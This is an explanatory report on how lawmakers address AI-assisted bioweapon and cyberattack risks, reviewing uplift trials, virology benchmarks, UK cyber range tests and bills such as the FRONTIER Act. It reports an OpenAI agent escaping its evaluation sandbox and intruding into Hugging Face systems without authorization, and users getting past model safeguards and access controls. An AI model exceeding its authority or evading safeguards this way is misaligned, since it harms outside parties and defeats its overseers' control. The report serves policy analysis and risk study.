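# Legislative responses to AI-enabled biological and cyber misuse

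## What is AI-enabled biological and cyber misuse, and what can lawmakers do about it?

AI-enabled misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Laws and bills on the most capable AI systems repeatedly address two forms of it, biological and cyber misuse.

Biological misuse is the use of AI to help make, acquire or release a pathogen or toxin to cause disease or death. For example, a person with little laboratory training might ask a chatbot why an attempt to grow a dangerous bacterium keeps failing, and get a usable answer. Cyber misuse is the use of AI to help break into computer systems, steal from them or disable them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes a case that one AI developer reported in November 2025. The developer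 said an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. Much of the disagreement over legislation starts from the fact that the cyber example happened while the biological one is hypothetical.

### The basic terms

Lawmakers mostly write these rules for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters usually use training compute instead, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). SB 315, a law that Illinois enacted in 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion). It puts heavier obligations on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's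 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, define frontier AI by what it can do and give no compute figure. Their definition probably tracks the danger better, but it gives companies no number to check their models against.

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and restrict some products to vetted customers. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added stronger filters in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a result is weaker evidence of danger than a test showing that the model would help.

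Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. To measure it, researchers typically give one group a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. A good deal of dangerous knowledge is already public, so a model that repeats a textbook adds little. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, applies the same idea. It counts help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available". It also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere. Other general-purpose AI models don't count as an alternative source, so a developer could not excuse its own model by showing that a rival's provides the same information.

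To assess risk, analysts need a threat assessment as well as a measure of uplift. A threat assessment is a structured judgement of who could do what harm, by what means and how likely it is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) shows that the risk depends heavily on who the actor is. A lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, so it can do more with the same information. Insiders can get past verification and monitoring. States may gain least relative to what they can already do, but a small gain for specialists with advanced laboratories could matter more than a large gain for a beginner.

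### Why lawmakers pair biology with computing

Both kinds of misuse draw on dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. A researcher who understands how a virus escapes the immune system can use that knowledge to design a vaccine, and a programmer who can find a security flaw in software can also fix it. This makes it hard to tell legitimate users from malicious ones by what they ask. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models, but it did not claim that they meant harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

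Lawmakers also worry that either kind of misuse could let a small group do damage that once took a large organisation. State law expresses this worry as a harm threshold, under which a risk is "catastrophic" if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the wording in Illinois is virtually identical to that in California and New York. The same definition can cover both kinds of misuse, because the casualty figure fits a biological attack and the property damage figure fits a cyberattack.

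There is a practical reason too. The same general-purpose model may be able to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure and write malicious code, and one company controls its release. A drafter who puts a duty on that company deals with both hazards at once. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June does this in a single phrase, which covers any AI that could substantially facilitate a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or offensive cyber weapon". (The first four of these usually go by the abbreviation CBRN.)

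### Where the two risks differ

A biological attack needs physical materials. The Congressional Research Service points out that someone has to turn an AI-generated design into real DNA and test it before anyone knows whether it works. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as the critical control point between the digital and the physical. They conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks, while hands-on skill and physical execution remain substantial barriers. A cyberattack has no such physical stage, since the attacker needs only a computer, a connection and software, and can copy a working tool for free.

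The evidence on biological and cyber misuse also differs. Deliberate biological attacks are rare, so analysts have few cases to study. Researchers who test whether AI helps with weapons development may inadvertently break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. They use harmless stand-in tasks instead, and disagree about how far the results apply to real weapons. Cyberattacks are common, but Bengio and colleagues caution that investigators can rarely tell how much AI contributed, since a rise in recorded attacks might only reflect better detection. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count cyberattacks and fraud among the risks that have already done tangible harm, and they think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood.

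Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defence. In computing, attackers and defenders often do the same thing, searching code for flaws, and whoever finds a flaw first has the advantage. A model that refuses all such requests therefore hinders defenders as well as attackers. Biology has this overlap too, because the models that could help with a pathogen also speed up work on vaccines and treatments. But a software company can release a patch within days of finding a flaw, while a new vaccine must first go through trials and manufacture. On balance, this supports tighter limits on a narrow set of biological requests, and vetted access rather than refusal in cybersecurity, although the biological limits would still burden legitimate biologists.

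### Misuse by a person and action by an agent

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of the closed environment where the company was evaluating it and intruded into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation. OpenAI had not authorised the agent to attack Hugging Face. The harm resembles cyber misuse, but no malicious user was behind it.

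Customer checks and request filters help against malicious users, but they do little about an agent that exceeds its authority during a company's own tests. That problem calls for containment, monitoring and a way to shut the system down. Some 2026 bills address only that problem. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, develop ways to discover and control agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

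Other texts put misuse and unauthorised action into one definition. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) lists three routes to a "catastrophic risk": a model helps someone with a CBRN or cyber weapon, a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evades the control of its developer or user. The California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has a narrower assistance clause that names only CBRN weapons. It covers cyberattacks in the clause on conduct without human oversight. Read literally, the statute leaves out a human hacker who directs a model at every step. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by adding cyber weapons to the assistance clause.

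### What each legal instrument can bind someone to do

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce. It can bind private companies and individuals within the legislature's territory. The Illinois law is a statute. The European Union's AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in every member state and has much the same force.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It binds agencies, but it affects companies only where existing statutes or federal money give those agencies power over them. President Trump's June 2026 order, for example, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models, but it could only ask developers to submit their models, up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett,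 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Executive orders do not directly bind states either. A December 2025 order told agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

An agency rule binds companies much as a statute does and can keep up with the technology more easily, but an agency can only issue rules within the authority a statute gives it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to issue rules on what the plan must contain, with a review at least once a year.

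In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that consists largely of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Because the accord is a public promise, a signatory that breaks it risks embarrassment and political pressure, but courts cannot enforce the accord itself.

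### The five levers

Whichever instrument they choose, lawmakers can intervene at several points between the building of a model and the harm to a victim.

Lawmakers can put duties on developers. The FRONTIER Act would require a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish its safety plan, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. Such duties have the most effect before a model is released, because once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy offline, where the developer can't monitor it.

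Governments can also restrict the release of AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly authorize the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

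Controls on physical inputs apply at a later stage and do not depend on which model an attacker used. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Recipients of federal life-science funding must now buy only from certified suppliers that make these checks. The requirement does not cover buyers without federal funding, which helps explain why a group of scientists and companies had asked Congress earlier in the year to make screening mandatory, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Cyberattacks have no comparable checkpoint. The closest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips, which affects who can train and run large models long before any particular attack.

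Criminal law and civil liability deter misuse by threatening consequences. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, carries enforceable penalties, but only for the agents on its list. Civil liability would make developers pay for harm to which their models contributed, giving them a reason to be careful even where no specific rule applies. Neither does much to deter an attacker who expects to escape the consequences or does not care about them.

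The remaining option is to spend on defence. Lau and colleagues describe "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse announced by the White House in July 2026, where government and industry can coordinate on security flaws that AI systems discover. Defence also works against attackers who use foreign, stolen or freely downloadable models, which are largely beyond a national legislature's rules for developers.

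### The position in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding rules for frontier AI developers, though New York's amended law and the Illinois law do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act. The US Congress has passed no such law, and in early December AP found no clear consensus on what one could include. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but with a Republican in the White House, the scope and timing of any federal law remain uncertain, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes.

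## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

AI already helps people substantially with the parts of the work they can do at a computer. The evidence that it helps beginners in the laboratory is much weaker, and the best of that evidence concerns models from 2025. How much legislators should worry therefore depends on how hard the laboratory work is and who is attempting it.

### From intent to attack

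To use a biological weapon, a person has to choose a pathogen or toxin, find out how to make it, obtain the materials, produce it, test it, make enough of it and release it. Chan and colleagues' review follows much the same sequence. A chatbot can help directly with choosing, reading and planning, because these take little more than a computer. Production, testing and scaling up take a laboratory and hands-on skill. Biologists call much of this skill tacit knowledge, because people learn it by doing and struggle to write it down. One example is judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

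An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so help with one stage matters less when the attacker is likely to fail at another. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 2% chance of managing the laboratory work. The chance of doing both is 1%, and a chatbot that made the planning flawless would raise it to 2%. For a trained microbiologist with the same chance of planning correctly but a 50% chance in the laboratory, the chatbot would raise the overall chance from 25% to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a study of beginners can't establish how much AI helps people with more training.

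### What each kind of evidence measures

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) identifies automated tests, expert red-teaming (in which specialists play the attacker) and trials with human users as the main methods for testing misuse risk. Policymakers also rely on expert judgement. The methods measure different things, and much of the public argument comes from treating a result from one as if it came from another.

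A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers can repeat it cheaply on every new model, but it measures how the model answers questions written by specialists. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Scores can also mislead. Chan and colleagues warn that a model may have seen similar questions in training, and that it can use simple statistical patterns to solve some tests built on genetic sequences.

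In a red-team planning exercise, people write attack plans and experts grade them. These exercises involve human users but don't show whether the plans would work. Specialists who probe a model and forecasters who estimate a risk can consider factors that no test covers, but their judgements usually lack a comparison group.

A randomised laboratory trial applies the uplift comparison to hands-on laboratory work. Researchers randomly choose who gets the AI, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. This is the only one of these methods that tests practical skill directly, but it is slow.

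### The early studies and the virology test

In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chatbots took less than an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of acquiring them. Two more careful studies followed in 2024. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most mildly over using the internet alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. RAND, an American think-tank, ran a red-team exercise and found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans written with a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and those written without one. Chan and colleagues cite all three studies. The studies are now dated because their models were far weaker than today's, and they also involved no laboratory work by participants.

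Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark, made it harder to argue that AI gives little help to someone making a biological weapon. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them, according to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about level with teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

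In the same article, novices who used AI scored 28% on the test. They did better than the experts, but only about half as well as the newest models did alone. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but it also suggests that people miss much of what a model could tell them.

The largest gains are in computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. Chan and colleagues put the gain in accuracy at 4.16-fold across eight sets of tasks. They also caution against comparing such figures directly with laboratory results, because the tasks and measures of success differ.

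### The 2025 laboratory trial

The strongest evidence on beginners is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve but not how.

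The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These counts are too small to show that AI gave no help. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, one would expect nine or ten successes in the AI group. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

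The trial is evidence against a very large effect for beginners using mid-2025 models. When planning it, the researchers assumed success rates equivalent to about 14 people without AI and 31 with it, but the results were nowhere near that.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of every 100 novices could do a task unaided, about 28 could do it with AI, with a range from 15 to 52, which includes no effect and a slight hindrance. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A modest benefit is still the most likely reading, and they estimated about an 85% probability that AI helped.

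Some of the detailed results also suggest that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Partial progress is some help to a person who has more time than the study's eight weeks.

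The trial was easier than real life in some ways. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. In other ways, it may understate what AI can do. Participants could not study between sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although that might have helped with troubleshooting. A researcher at METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, helped run the trial and points this out. Trial results depend on the user's skill as well as the model's ability, and users may become more skilled even if the model does not improve.

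### How far to trust the experts

The trial was also a rare chance to check expert opinion against results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they were out. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%, though there were only 17 virologists.

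Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results. These estimates include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so they are not estimates of AI-enabled terrorism. The median rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They evidently thought that the risk depends on novices' skill, but also on many other factors.

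This record is a reason for some caution about expert testers' testimony. In April 2026 the New York Times reported the experiences of several biosecurity specialists who test chatbots for AI companies. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said that a chatbot had volunteered dangerous steps he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Relman is well placed to judge whether an answer is correct and alarming, but his test did not address whether a beginner could act on it or could have found it elsewhere.

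### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle, because the physical work remains and experiments often fail for reasons not covered in the instructions. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. On this view, a model that scores well on troubleshooting questions can give informed advice but not hands-on help. The trial offers some support for this, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One would expect that result if the missing skill is easier to show than to describe.

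Others reply that people overestimate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, or at least how long it will last. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that makes this argument and reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from synthetic DNA. This does not show that novices can succeed with that guidance. But the trial also provides some evidence for this view, since more than half of the unaided novices managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

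Participants struggled with DNA assembly for a different reason. They had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Better models could correct this problem, since it came from bad information rather than poor manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer such errors.

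Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. A lone attacker would still need access to such a robot, and assembling DNA is only one of many steps in making a biological weapon.

The sceptics seem to me to have the stronger case for beginners using 2025 models. Their case is less certain for 2026 models, because bad advice was part of what held the novices back.

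### Users who already have the skill

The need for hands-on skill does not hold back people who already have it, and the AI companies' statements have shifted accordingly, from beginners towards trained people and organised programmes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Its safeguards at the time were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

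By February 2026 Anthropic was less sure. It said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, could help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction, Zhang reports. It added that getting a clear answer from existing tests might soon be difficult or impossible. This is again weak evidence of danger, but it means the tests had stopped providing reassurance.

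In the September report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Some involved bird flu and the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and others involved toxins. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The users had bypassed regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their research. Over one 30-day period, Anthropic counted about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

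CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic did not assert that the scientists meant harm. Anthropic said that the cases "provide evidence of capability" but could not show that anyone would use that capability for a weapon. Evading the controls is a weak sign of intent here, because a scientist in a blocked region would have to do so even to work on a vaccine.

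The cases also don't measure uplift, since nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic withheld their names and institutions, so outside researchers can't check its account. The report does show that skilled people find the models useful enough for sensitive work that they will go to some trouble to get access.

AI models' safeguards are far from reliable. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) reports that the team got many of 14 leading models to answer dangerous biological requests that they should have refused. The paper's abstract says the team physically produced selected designs, but its introduction contradicts this, saying the team did not carry out the synthesis, for safety reasons. The paper is best read as evidence that safeguards fail, not that a user could build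 a weapon.

### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological parts. A chatbot explains things, whereas a design tool produces a candidate sequence that the user must know how to specify, make and test. A design tool therefore offers less than a chatbot to a beginner and potentially more to a specialist, who might use it to make something that does not exist in nature.

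Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to propose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people, then made and tested 285 of the designs. Sixteen worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. *Science* published the study in August 2026, and NPR's *Researchers have successfully used AI to create brand new viruses* (2026) described it as the first time researchers had used AI to generate novel viruses in a laboratory.

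The result supports both sides of the argument. AI designed working viruses, some of which reproduced faster than the natural one. But a skilled team had to build and test hundreds of designs to find them, the genome was very small, and the successful viruses were closely related to known ones. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown experimentally that it worked. Such a pathogen would also need to spread between people, cause disease and survive outside the body, which a new genetic sequence does not guarantee.

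Design tools are harder to safeguard than chatbots. Most work on sequences rather than requests in ordinary language, so they cannot recognise a malicious purpose and refuse. Many are also free to download. In a survey cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers can leave dangerous viruses out of the training data. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 did this, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability with further training, though the gain was modest.

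The two kinds of system are also becoming less distinct. Chatbot-style models can now operate specialised software, and Chan and colleagues report that Claude has autonomously designed new proteins, which researchers then validated in experiments. If this trend continues, a user may need less expertise to run a design tool.

### The missing evidence

As of October 2026, no known published laboratory trial had tested novices using 2026 models. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that if the earlier trial were repeated in 2026, about 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, up from 5.2% in the original. However, forecasters have often underestimated how fast models improve on benchmarks.

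One problem is that such trials are slow. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year to prepare, and developers released new frontier models while it was still running. The METR researcher proposes two such trials a year to check whether the cheaper benchmarks still predict practical skill. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark. According to METR, the main difficulty is a shortage of people who can run the trials.

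Even fewer trials have involved skilled users, although the concern has shifted towards them. Such trials would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work itself could produce dangerous knowledge.

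## How much does AI help an attacker break into computers?

Cyber misuse is easier to test than biological misuse because researchers can simulate a whole company network and let a model attack it from start to finish. By December 2026, the newest models could take over a small but well-secured test network without human help. Real attackers also use AI, but so far they seem to use it mostly to exploit old weaknesses faster and more cheaply. It is rarely clear how much the AI contributed to these attacks.

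### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or AI models can attack without affecting real systems. Researchers also use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but these mostly test one skill at a time. A range tests whether a model can carry out dozens of steps in sequence, as an intruder on a real network has to.

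A model's chance of completing an attack depends heavily on the number of steps. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each step right and could not retry, it would complete 32 steps only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish more than 70% of the time. Models can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why a model slightly more reliable than its predecessor can suddenly start finishing a cyber range.

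The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

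AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's first count for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with much confidence. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The newer Mythos also finished a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never finished it. This is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

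Both ranges were easier targets than many real networks. They had no staff watching for intruders and responding to them, and no defensive software. Models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Each attempt also started after the attacker had gained access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

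### The harder test of December 2026

AISI then spent five months on a range called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route to compromise for the model to find, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

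AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The small number of runs matters much less when the results differ this sharply. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, so the cost would deter few attackers.

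The test still had important limitations. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team was monitoring them. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would break in from outside. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

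There are also reasons to think the result understates the danger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve its performance. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. He said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. Attackers with thousands of organisations to choose from can target the poorly defended ones, so a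 model can help them even if it cannot break into the best-defended.

A separate test also found a large improvement, though the testers worked with OpenAI on it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The public does not get the version that AISI tested. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cyber on its own risk scale and trains it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in company tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk, which should catch some who keep trying.

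### How fast the models are improving

To track progress across models, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over two years, tasks would become 8 times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

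AISI warns against projecting any of these trends forward, and says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It could not tell whether the two models had broken from the trend once or started a faster one, partly because the test had become too easy for them. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what the newest models can do.

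Other groups found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results for software tasks in general. The agreement between these estimates makes it more credible that progress was rapid up to early 2026. It is less useful for predicting when a model will be able to carry out a particular attack. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy is a good reason to distrust such predictions.

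### AI in real attacks

The best-known case of misuse is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, often called GTG-1002 after the company's label for the attackers. This is the case Bengio and colleagues describe in which AI did 80–90% of the work. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, treats it as the point at which AI went from assisting hackers to carrying out attacks itself. Both publications rely on Anthropic's account, so neither independently confirms it. Anthropic was well placed to see what its model did, since the attackers were using its service. It is harder to know how the company arrived at a percentage, or how far the attackers would have got with ordinary hacking tools.

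In 2026 Google reported that someone had used AI to develop an exploit (a way to take advantage of a flaw) for a previously unknown software flaw. This is a different kind of claim, because defenders have no patch ready for a flaw they don't know about. It too is a company's account of its own finding.

Most of the recent activity looks more ordinary. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software originally built for security testing. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is a form of uplift because it lets a person carry out more attacks,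 though not more difficult ones.

Two days later, an attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which took its online welfare and pension services down as a precaution. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government did not name a suspect or say which agency had made the assessment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly cautions against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding. Speed is weak evidence by itself, since conventional hacking software is also fast.

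### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that agents it had been testing in a cyber evaluation had probably carried out the attack.

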